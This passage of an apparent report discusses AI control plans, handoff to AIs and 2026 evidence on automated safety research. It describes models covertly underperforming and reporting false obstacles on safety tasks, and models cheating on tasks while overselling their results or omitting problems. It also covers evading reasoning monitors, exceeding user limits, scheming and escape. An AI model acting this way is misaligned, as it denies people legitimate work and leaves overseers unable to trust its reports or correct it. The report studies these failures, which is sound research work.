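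That distinction matters for Shlegeris's advice. Staff who only think the policies are bad can stay and try to add better safeguards. If they also can't trust the leaders, they have to consider that the company might remove those safeguards just when they are needed, or use the team's presence to reassure the public in the meantime.

The people who left also knew more about their chances of success than any outsider. One reader took their departure as a sign that safety work inside those companies was less likely to succeed. This is some evidence against staying, but not very strong, because people also leave when they are exhausted or aren't meeting the company's expectations. The same reader noted that they may cite safety because it sounds like a better reason. Even someone who left because they expected to achieve little may have been comparing the job with an excellent alternative. Another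 reader asked whether the easy things a person can do without antagonizing anyone are worth more than what the same person could do at another company.

Resigning can help build political will. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *openai safety teams departure is a fire alarm* said that the senior half of OpenAI's safety team had quit within three months. It argued that these people were giving up large salaries and risking their shares in the company, so the public should believe their warnings and governments should pass binding rules. Such sacrifices do make a warning more credible, but people who resign can no longer watch the next model. *Have we already lost?* reports that OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities, has also had a fair number of departures.

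The best argument for a member of a very small team to stay a while longer is that they can usually still resign next month, whereas a company that was glad to see them go is unlikely to take them back. The danger is that each new model to guard becomes another reason not to leave yet. Staff could protect themselves against this by agreeing in advance on what would make them leave, such as an order to switch off a safeguard after it had caught an AI scheming.

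## Do control-based plans avoid having to solve alignment?

No, but AI control lets a developer use AIs before anyone has solved alignment, and the AIs' work may help solve it. A plan that goes on to superintelligence eventually needs AIs that people can trust. In his February 2026 essay for Redwood Research on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt writes that control becomes infeasible once AIs are capable enough. This is consistent with Redwood Research's original case for control, which covered only early AIs.

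Control would also be unsuitable after handoff, when AIs decide the overall strategy for dealing with AI risk. Although it can stop an AI from copying itself out of a data centre, it can't protect people from a bad decision that they have authorised the AI to make. Greenblatt sees one possible exception, in which trustworthy AIs of about human ability control a more capable one, but someone would still have to align the human-level AIs first.

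Redwood hopes to make the alignment problem smaller. People, with a lot of help from controlled AIs, would align AIs about as capable as top human experts. Those aligned AIs would then work out how to align their successors.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes trust handoffs from decision handoffs. In a trust handoff, AIs become able to do people great harm, and people rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AIs make the important decisions in practice, even if a human still signs off on them. The draft compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

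An AI can be fit for one kind of handoff and not the other. Similarly, a charity's board may be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or refuse to be dismissed, but still reject the candidate because they would take more risks with the charity than the board wants.

Control ends at the trust handoff, the point where AIs become able to take over the world. A company could reach that point without noticing if it trained a more capable model and kept its old safeguards. The AI Futures Project expects powerful people to make this handoff too early and then wait too long to let AIs make decisions. For a while, AIs might be able to take over the world but not be allowed to use their abilities to make it safer.

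In a comment on the draft, Greenblatt said his essay is about an almost complete handoff of decisions, at least for safety work at an AI company. He also disagreed with the draft's rule of thumb that people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs. He thinks it could well be right to give up control while there is still a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. The draft's author admitted that this might happen but didn't want anyone to start treating it as reasonable.

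Another reader found the idea of a trust handoff unclear. For example, a company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, but few people would say that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. The reader would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether power lies with one AI or many competing ones. This correction seems fair. If AIs from several companies keep monitoring one another, people may retain some protection after they can no longer supervise the AIs themselves, but only as long as the AIs don't collude.

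### What the AIs must be like

In the same comment, Greenblatt lists three requirements for a decision handoff that is likely to go well. The AIs must not be seeking power for themselves. They must really be trying to do what people want, even on tasks where nobody can check their work. And they must be wise and competent at such tasks, such as setting a company's safety strategy. He suspects that the last two requirements may be bigger obstacles in practice than power-seeking.

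In his essay, he says he thinks somewhat more of the risk on the default path comes from AIs that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from schemers, at least if companies hand off work to AIs at a fairly low level of capability. For a developer that tries hard and has months of lead, he thinks most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. A careful company can fix many of the other faults, but it is hard to rule out that an AI is hiding its aims.

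The AIs also have to stay trustworthy over many years' worth of work. Greenblatt imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working perhaps 50 times as fast as a person for months, so each copy would do about four years of work in a month. Over a decade or two's worth of work, the AIs' aims might slowly change, or the AIs might talk one another into a delusion that no human is following closely enough to notice.

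His rough target is a situation as acceptable as having a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers do the work. He thinks judgement at the level of Shah, Kokotajlo, Soares or Jared Kaplan of Anthropic would probably be enough, even though these four disagree enormously. In his view, poorer judgement within that range would mostly waste effort, perhaps making the work five times slower. That would be tolerable for AIs with years to spare, but with only a one-month lead they would get through about six days' worth of work.

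Companies will meet some of these requirements anyway, because customers want AIs that follow instructions and do hard jobs well. But companies have little commercial reason to eliminate scheming, since a schemer biding its time looks at least as good as an honest AI. A company may also have reasons to avoid an AI with excellent judgement. If that AI were also honest, it might tell the staff that their employer had been very reckless. It might also advise slowing down, and the company's leaders might ignore it.

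### The Basin of Good Deference

The AIs that people first hand off to will have flaws, and Greenblatt's plan relies on those AIs to correct them. If they are good enough to make their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent while avoiding catastrophe, he says they are in a "Basin of Good Deference". The name comes from the way a ball placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom.

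A simple model shows why the start matters. Suppose that each generation of AIs passes on a share r of its own flaws to the next and adds c new ones:

flaws in the next generation = r × flaws in this generation + c

With r = 0.5 and c = 1, AIs that start with 10 flaws build successors with 6, then 4, then 3, and the number settles at 2. With r = 1.2, the flaws increase from 10 to 13, then to about 17 and 21. Real flaws can't be counted like this, and r would depend on how good the AIs were. Good AIs would notice and fix most of their own flaws, while AIs with poor judgement might make changes they wrongly believed were improvements. The edge of the basin is where the number of flaws stops settling at a low level and starts growing with each generation.

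Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he says it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to get into. If there were no basin, people could still give AIs other work, but they couldn't leave them to build their own successors. People would need an alternative, such as a very long pause or emulated human minds.

Staying in the basin takes effort beyond making AIs more capable. Greenblatt calls the ratio of this extra effort to the effort spent on capabilities the "deference-goodness tax". He thinks the tax could be negligible if researchers had already found methods that keep working as AIs improve, or far above 100% if keeping AIs aligned and wise took ten times as much work as making them smarter.

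The tax matters because it uses up lead time. Suppose AIs need two months of research to become capable enough to make the world safe, and the tax is 150%. Staying in the basin on the way then takes them another three months. If their lead is one month, they have to gain the other two by slowing their rivals down. Greenblatt expects the tax to fall eventually, because he thinks that extra thinking helps this work more than it helps capabilities, and that AIs will make thinking plentiful.

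His guess that AIs would have a better than 90% chance of success with about a month's lead applies only if the first handoff starts well. It is not a 90% chance for the whole plan. If there were a 50% chance of a good start, and AIs with a bad start still succeeded 10% of the time, the total would be

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

On these illustrative numbers, 45 of the 50 percentage points of failure risk come from a bad start. A good start means AIs that aren't scheming and that do honest, competent work on tasks nobody can check, which amounts to having solved alignment for AIs of about human ability.

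### Research that looks right and isn't

The best-known argument against control research is that it guards against the wrong failure. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) expects the danger to come from superintelligence, after early AIs have failed to solve the problem of aligning it. He argues that the early AIs themselves probably won't be what kills people.

In the story he considers most typical, a company asks its AIs to solve alignment and they produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company's researchers can't tell, because they don't understand the problem well enough and can't safely build a superintelligence to test the answer. They believe they have a solution, so the company goes ahead. No AI schemes at any point. In one variant, the AIs flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. In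 another, somebody correctly concludes that an AI isn't scheming, but its research is still wrong.

Wentworth thinks 2–20% is a sensible probability for early AIs scheming successfully, but he thinks most of the danger is elsewhere.

Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he didn't think it showed that control should get less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was robustly good. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, and said Redwood hoped to do more of it. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

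One reader put made-up numbers on Wentworth's argument, using

chance of survival = chance of surviving early AIs × chance of surviving superintelligence

The reader assumed that early AIs pose a 10% risk and superintelligence a 99% risk, and that spending a billion dollars on either danger would roughly double the odds of surviving it.

| Where the billion goes | Survives early AIs | Survives superintelligence | Survives both |
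|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |

In this example, the gain from alignment research is 18 times the gain from control research, though both may be excellent ways to spend the money, as the reader concluded. Even if the risk from superintelligence were only 50%, the gain would be about 15 percentage points for alignment and 2.5 for control. To favour control, one has to believe either that early AIs are the greater danger or that a dollar achieves much more in control research. The second is plausible, because researchers can test control methods now, but nobody has measured it.

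Another objection in the same discussion was that companies would use controlled AIs to speed up work on superintelligence as well as on alignment. Suppose solving alignment would take 30 years at today's pace and building superintelligence would take 10. If AIs speed up both tenfold, the times fall to three years and one year, and alignment still comes too late. A defender of control replied that this is a problem for nearly every plan that doesn't include a pause, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. Still, the objection shows why the lettered plans need political will as well as control.

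Another reply was that early AIs only have to help people build trustworthy AIs that can replace human safety researchers, not solve alignment for superintelligence. The critic who had worried about the need for new ideas agreed that this made things much better, but was still nervous about trusting AIs that much. Slop remains a danger even then, since research on making human-level AIs trustworthy can also look right but be wrong. It should be easier to catch, though, because people can study these AIs before handing anything over to them.

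### Could control make people too comfortable?

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, fears that control will prevent the accidents that would have taught people to be careful. He expects control to make little difference if alignment is going well, but if it is going badly, control might stop the medium-sized incidents but not the very large ones. He thinks the rest of society, which is already hard to overthrow, would have stopped most of the medium-sized attacks anyway and been seriously frightened by them.

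He compares control to a dam that can hold back the floods that come every ten years but not those that come every fifty. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the larger flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also expects companies to play down any incident they prevent and to announce that their safety systems worked as designed.

A defender of control answered that very few accidents would be large enough to shock people but small enough to be worth having. A power-seeking AI capable of escaping would probably avoid obvious damage until it had a good chance of winning. The public would never see an AI sabotaging research or running secret copies of itself inside the company, and without control, the company might not see it either. The defender thought that looking for misbehaviour was more likely to produce evidence than waiting for it to cause harm.

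Kulveit expects AIs to be clumsier than that. He thinks it is much harder to seek power invisibly than visibly, so even quite smart AIs will make mistakes in public. His example is Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed users in 2023. He also points out that it took deaths in air crashes to make governments regulate aviation safety, and he doubts that a company would shut down a model just because it had caught the model misbehaving.

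The Hugging Face hack gives Kulveit some support, since AIs caused a serious incident outside their own company while they were still too weak to take over. But his argument works best against control that a company keeps to itself. If outsiders can investigate the attempts a company catches, people can learn from them without anyone getting hurt. Another reader objected that it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit replied that he wasn't asking anyone to create warning shots.

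### Will human-level AIs be around for long enough?

All of this assumes a period in which AIs are good enough to do the research but too weak to defeat the people guarding them. Researchers at Redwood and MIRI have argued about how much such a period would help. Shlegeris thinks a few years with roughly human-level AIs would change the situation a great deal, because people could use them for research, study how misalignment develops, and have them guard against later AIs. One person on his side thought a three-year period made a takeover look about a third as likely. Someone on MIRI's side doubted such a period would change the conclusion.

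Yudkowsky answers that slow progress doesn't remove the first critical try. He compares the situation to a city raising a dragon. People can learn a lot while the dragon is small, but whether it takes a day or a decade to grow, it will eventually be able to burn the city down, and what they learned has to still apply then.

He illustrated this with two dozen things that change between the safe period and the dangerous one. People notice early signs of 12 and foresee another six, but the last six take them by surprise. If a third of their solutions then fail, he said, everyone is dead. A reader objected that two thirds of the solutions working ought to be plenty. Who is right depends on whether every solution has to work or only one. If there are six, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working, the chance that all six work is about 9%, while the chance that at least one works is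 99.9%. Every safeguard has to work if the AI will attack after getting past any one of them. If the AI has to get past every monitor without being caught, one working monitor is enough, unless the same trick fools them all.

Shlegeris argued that the risk of this step depends on when AIs start wanting to take over, compared with when they become able to. If the desire comes much later than the ability, people will have very capable AI helpers that aren't plotting against them. If it comes much earlier, people can study the plotting in AIs too weak to succeed and test remedies. The worst case is that both come at about the same time, which he saw no strong reason to expect. He didn't claim that the step could be made free of risk.

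His argument is weakest where an AI can tell a test from a real opportunity. One participant compared this to a satellite that runs different software in "test mode" and "launch mode", but that engineers may test only in test mode. Fast progress makes this worse because the two points would be close together in time even if they were far apart in ability, which is another reason to want the extra years of Plan A.

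### If people can't check the research, who can?

The plan is circular because people need alignment research before they can trust the AIs, but the AIs do most of that research and people can't fully check it. It is therefore unclear what would show that the AIs were fit for handoff.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They assume that the first AI isn't scheming. That AI helps produce the evidence that the second AI is safe, the second does the same for the third, and so on up to superintelligence. They argue that this chain could still end in disaster, because the safety assessments might be convincing but wrong.

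Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training rewards AIs for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. AIs also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an AI might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

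Even sound pieces of research can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose a company has five kinds of evidence, each of which would wrongly clear a scheming AI one time in five. If they are independent, the chance that all five clear a schemer is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But suppose all five rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would clear a schemer if it is. The chance is then at least 5%, more than 150 times as high. AIs with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

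In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Nobody died from that mistake, but researchers might discover a mistake about alignment only when AIs take over.

Part of the work avoids this circularity because its results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods that AI agents devised for faults such as deception outperformed the one-off ideas of 28 human researchers. But existing benchmarks were enough to compare those methods, and no benchmark can show whether a company should trust its AIs with everything.

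Bowkis and colleagues see two main possibilities for that. One is generalisation, which means training AIs on tasks that people can check and predicting how they will behave on tasks that people can't. Greenblatt suggests ways to test such predictions. A company could deliberately train an AI with poor oversight, then judge the results with much better oversight to see how badly the AI has gone wrong. If the AI does well however weak the oversight was, there is more reason to expect good work on tasks that people can't check. A company could also ask an AI to rediscover difficult conceptual research that MIRI and others never published.

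He also proposes a long trial. If the AIs would have five months to work after handoff, they could first spend one month on a safer project. At 50 times human speed, each would do about four years of work in that month. But people might need many months, or even years, to judge the result.

The other possibility is scalable oversight, in which AIs help people check AIs. For instance, two AIs might debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest one finds the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the *Automated alignment* paper, told 80,000 Hours that in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, some won by making a false argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw somewhere. Irving said that researchers still have no good solution.

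Control makes it harder for a scheming AI to sabotage these tests or do damage during them. It also gives people time to gather evidence that doesn't come from the AI they are judging. But the reasoning remains circular unless people can learn enough from what they can check to trust what they can't check, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

Irving's view of the leading companies is similar. He worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In the interview, which Reed recorded in June 2026, he said the companies combine giving models a good character, having AIs supervise one another, and monitoring them closely, including with control. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

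Irving expects a "phase shift" when AIs become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the evidence so far comes from before that shift. At DeepMind, he worked on a model that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. When his team taught it to write poetry, it wrote horribly racist poems. Newer models probably generalise better, as Irving partly accepts, but he doesn't think companies should rely on this as much as they do. He wants AI development to slow down now, while researchers find out which methods deserve trust.

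A company without that option would have to decide anyway. Greenblatt says he is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that a handoff would go well. He would hand off once doing so seemed better than the alternatives. The alternatives get worse as time runs out, so a company could follow this rule correctly and still hand everything to AIs that it thought were probably scheming.

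## Can AIs that nobody trusts do useful safety work?

Plans A to D all rely on AIs to do a large share of the safety research, much of it before anyone can trust them. In 2026 researchers got some direct evidence on whether this can work. AIs became very good at research with a clear measure of success. They were much less reliable at reporting what they had left undone, and one leading model did worse work when a task looked like safety research.

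### How good are AIs at research?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AIs choose experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The AI under test only described experiments. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported back. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing time. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. The measure was

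compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed for a given score ÷ computing time the AI needed for the same score

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours for experiments that took the best expert 40. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run with an expert cost $9,123.

For a company that has paused with a rival close behind, finishing experiments in less than half the time is a large gain. But safety research often has no clear score, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to check. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts never tried the harder version, so their performance might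 have fallen just as much. Still, 0.54 is probably a better guide to safety work than the headline figure.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the submissions for new ideas. An AI sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found that none had a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AIs are less original than experts on a short project, though solving alignment may take more originality than either group showed. The models were clearly worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

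In Jaffe and Sherburn's main set-up, the AI that designed the experiments couldn't run code, and other AIs checked the messages to and from it. In a side experiment, they let one model, Opus 4.8, do the whole job by itself. Dividing and checking the work raised the cost per run from $101 to $190 without measurably harming the research, since Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 under that arrangement and 0.80 alone. The checks were meant to enforce the rules of the test, not to stop a schemer, so real control would probably cost more.

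TasteVal doesn't test whether an AI can pick problems worth solving. Anthropic has a separate benchmark, called TASTE, that tests one part of this skill by asking a model to choose the better of two proposals for safety research, for 92 pairs of proposals. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agree, but it estimates that human researchers still agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A company that wants to know whether its AIs have good judgement about safety research therefore has only a fairly rough standard to measure them against.

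### How much faster is research going?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

In a more independent assessment, METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno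 a la IA* (2026) reports its rough estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

It is easy to confuse this doubling with the threefold speed-up that ends the preparation phase in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap. Their threshold refers to research labour, and METR measured the pace of progress. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so doubling the labour usually less than doubles the pace. Suppose, only for illustration, that

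speed-up of progress = (speed-up of research labour)^0.5

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, it has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which would take 1.8² ≈ 3.2 times as much labour. If AI accounts for the same share of the increase under METR's low figure of 1.3, the result is about 1.5 times as much labour, and under its high figure of 3, about 6.8 times. So we can't tell from METR's headline number whether Anthropic has reached the roadmap's threshold.

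More direct evidence on labour isn't much help. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

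A faster pace affects the plans even if nobody knows exactly what is causing it. A rival that was six months behind at the old pace would catch a paused leader in three months if its rate of progress also doubled. In the earlier illustration of Plan C, that cuts the safety work done during the pause from 28 months' worth to 7. METR studied only Anthropic, so whether its rivals have sped up as much is unknown. The acceleration also seems to have surprised people who plan for it. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

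For now, people direct most of the work. Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish read the assessment as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is a fairly good situation for control, because a person who directs the work closely has more chances to notice that something is wrong. The situation will get worse as AIs lead more of the work.

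METR also warned that its index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Safety research could be lagging well behind without the index showing it.

### Work that only looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt wrote that, in his experience, AIs working on long and difficult projects often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He bases this mostly on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he thinks the way he uses AIs makes the problem more common than in ordinary use.

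Once, he had several AIs work on the same problem in parallel and asked another to merge their solutions. One AI had cheated blatantly, which made its results look much better than the others'. The merging AI knew this and said so as soon as he asked, but it hadn't mentioned it before then, so he had wasted time having it improve a merged solution that included the cheat. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

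Greenblatt also found that using a second AI as a reviewer helps, but less than one might hope. Reviewers believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Runs with cheating tended to achieve less but look better, so a reviewer's score was sometimes a poor guide to real progress. AIs that later worked on the same project usually didn't point out the earlier cheating either, and he thinks this was probably partly because the write-ups had convinced them. Adding more reviewers may therefore help less than it seems to, since one misleading write-up could fool several of them.

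The rate of cheating seems to depend heavily on the task. Jaffe and Sherburn used tasks with explicit rules and clear scores, and found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions. But their auditor was itself based on Opus 5.5, and the paper describes people checking only what it flagged, not the work it passed.

Greenblatt doesn't think the AIs he used were sabotaging his work or had coherent aims of their own. He suspects that training on tasks that are hard to grade has taught them to appear successful. This is an unexpected problem for plans based on control, because AIs can be too honest to lie when asked directly and still be too unreliable to run a research programme, and defences against escape don't address that. This unreliability also affects safety work more than work on making AIs more capable. He thinks the difference was probably modest in April but expects it to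 grow as companies fix the parts of the problem that their customers notice.

People can see this failure, complain about it and train against it, which is encouraging. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to usefulness, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought something similar was very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work is. These tasks include the conceptual questions that AIs would have to answer before and after handoff.

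Later models haven't clearly improved. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Worse work on safety research

GPT-6 Astra had already shown a more worrying problem, which OpenAI described in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. In August, OpenAI's researchers had begun to notice the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher, who was using it to evaluate sabotage by models, made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after switching to another model.

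OpenAI tested this suspicion with pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, the code in each pair was technically the same, and only the names, comments and documentation differed. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AIs more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

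OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what explained the difference.

| Runs included | Gap between capabilities and safety versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where the reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs where the reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Open refusals and stated decisions account for only 1.3 points of the 6-point gap. The rest nearly vanishes when runs with any ethical doubt are excluded, so the doubt is closely associated with the poor work, though this doesn't prove that the doubt caused it. When Astra was told to be careful, the gap grew by half.

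OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and records of staff use show how hard it is to find. According to OpenAI figures in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests, and expressed ethical doubt in 7.9% of safety requests. Out of 10,000 safety requests, a company would find about 25 where the model had plainly decided to hold back. If it also examined every case of doubt, it would have about 790 to read, and most of them might be harmless.

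Control-based plans most need to detect this failure. An AI that tries to break out of a data centre has to do something a guard can recognise, but when an AI quietly does poor research, the result looks like an ordinary failure, and its developers may conclude that a promising safety method doesn't work. If AIs completed safety work at ten sixteenths of the expected rate throughout Plan C's illustrative pause, the company would get about 17 months of work instead of 28 and might not know it.

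OpenAI found no sign in Astra's reasoning that it was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its release or strategically obstruct safety research. The company thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution, although it can't rule out motives that don't appear in the reasoning. Much safety research involves tasks that look bad out of context, such as training a model to misbehave so that researchers can study it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks such tasks resemble what models have learned to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse outright.

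Neel Nanda, another researcher, responded to this kind of explanation by saying that an aligned model would simply tell the user it didn't want to help. That seems right, and models can do this. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn knew which result was missing. Nate Soares of MIRI drew a stronger conclusion from Astra, taking the surprise as a sign that developers don't understand what is going on inside their models and should back off before letting AIs improve themselves.

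Soares has a point about understanding, because OpenAI never found the exact cause. But it did find useful leads. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, and grew to 6 points by the end. One of the graders used in that stage somewhat favoured covert underperformance over both open refusal and full effort. When OpenAI removed the effect of one set of training data from the finished model, the gap disappeared, but further experiments didn't show that the data alone was responsible. Researchers have these leads because the model still behaved differently in the two versions.

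A scheming AI might leave researchers much less evidence that it is holding back. OpenAI's test can detect only a difference in performance between two kinds of task, so it would miss a model that held back equally on both. Researchers would need another measure of what the model could do, and there may not be one once the model is more capable than its supervisors. With current models, switching to a different one worked for the researcher whose project had stalled. Safety teams could routinely give a sample of their most important work to a second model, as long as it doesn't share the first model's fault.

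### How careful are the developers?

A control system also depends on the people who run it. In April 2026 Redwood Research wrote about how Anthropic had accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning, which developers read to find out what a model is planning. If training penalises what the reasoning reveals, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks better without behaving any better, and the developers lose some of their best evidence. This mistake didn't require any hostile action by an AI, and it happened at a company that puts more effort into safety than most. That is a bad sign for any plan that needs a rushed company to run many safeguards without mistakes.

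METR (2026), an outside reviewer, also criticized the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR learned little about the overall risk from a staff survey that Anthropic cited, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress would accelerate substantially before AIs could fully automate research. Six months later, METR estimated that progress had doubled. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details would help other developers go faster, but accepted that it made METR's work harder to check.

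The evidence on how companies respond to obvious failures is more encouraging. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then let some staff use it again. A company following Plan C would want to do the same with every failure it catches.

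OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more likely to exceed the limits users set and less reliable in explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. So a leading company will sometimes accept a commercial cost because a model reports its own work badly. In November, though, OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models despite the more frequent omissions already described. It may have judged these omissions much less serious than Astra's problems, but it was deciding under competitive pressure how much unreported failure to accept. A company about to rely on AIs for its safety research would face the same decision with more at stake.

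## How much political will is there, and which plan should people prepare for?

OpenAI made those release decisions alone, because no agreement between governments limits how fast a company may develop AI. By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing the dangers but had not agreed to slow their companies down.

### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Their May talks in Beijing covered AI guardrails but ended with nothing signed, as Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

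In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a US-China AI Dialogue and that the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). After that month's Washington summit, Axios reported that the US had announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had said beforehand that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

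The Business Times' *'Under human control'* describes the summit as the first time Xi and Trump jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said AI development should always stay under human control. Trump had already posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that the talks were going on while Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails.

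The same thing happened in Shenzhen in November. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But on the day they met, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

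Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has Trump opposing "globalist" regulation, where Bloomberg has "robust". The difference matters a little because opposing "globalist" regulation leaves more room for domestic rules, which Kokotajlo now wants to start with. In both versions, though, Trump went on to reject anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

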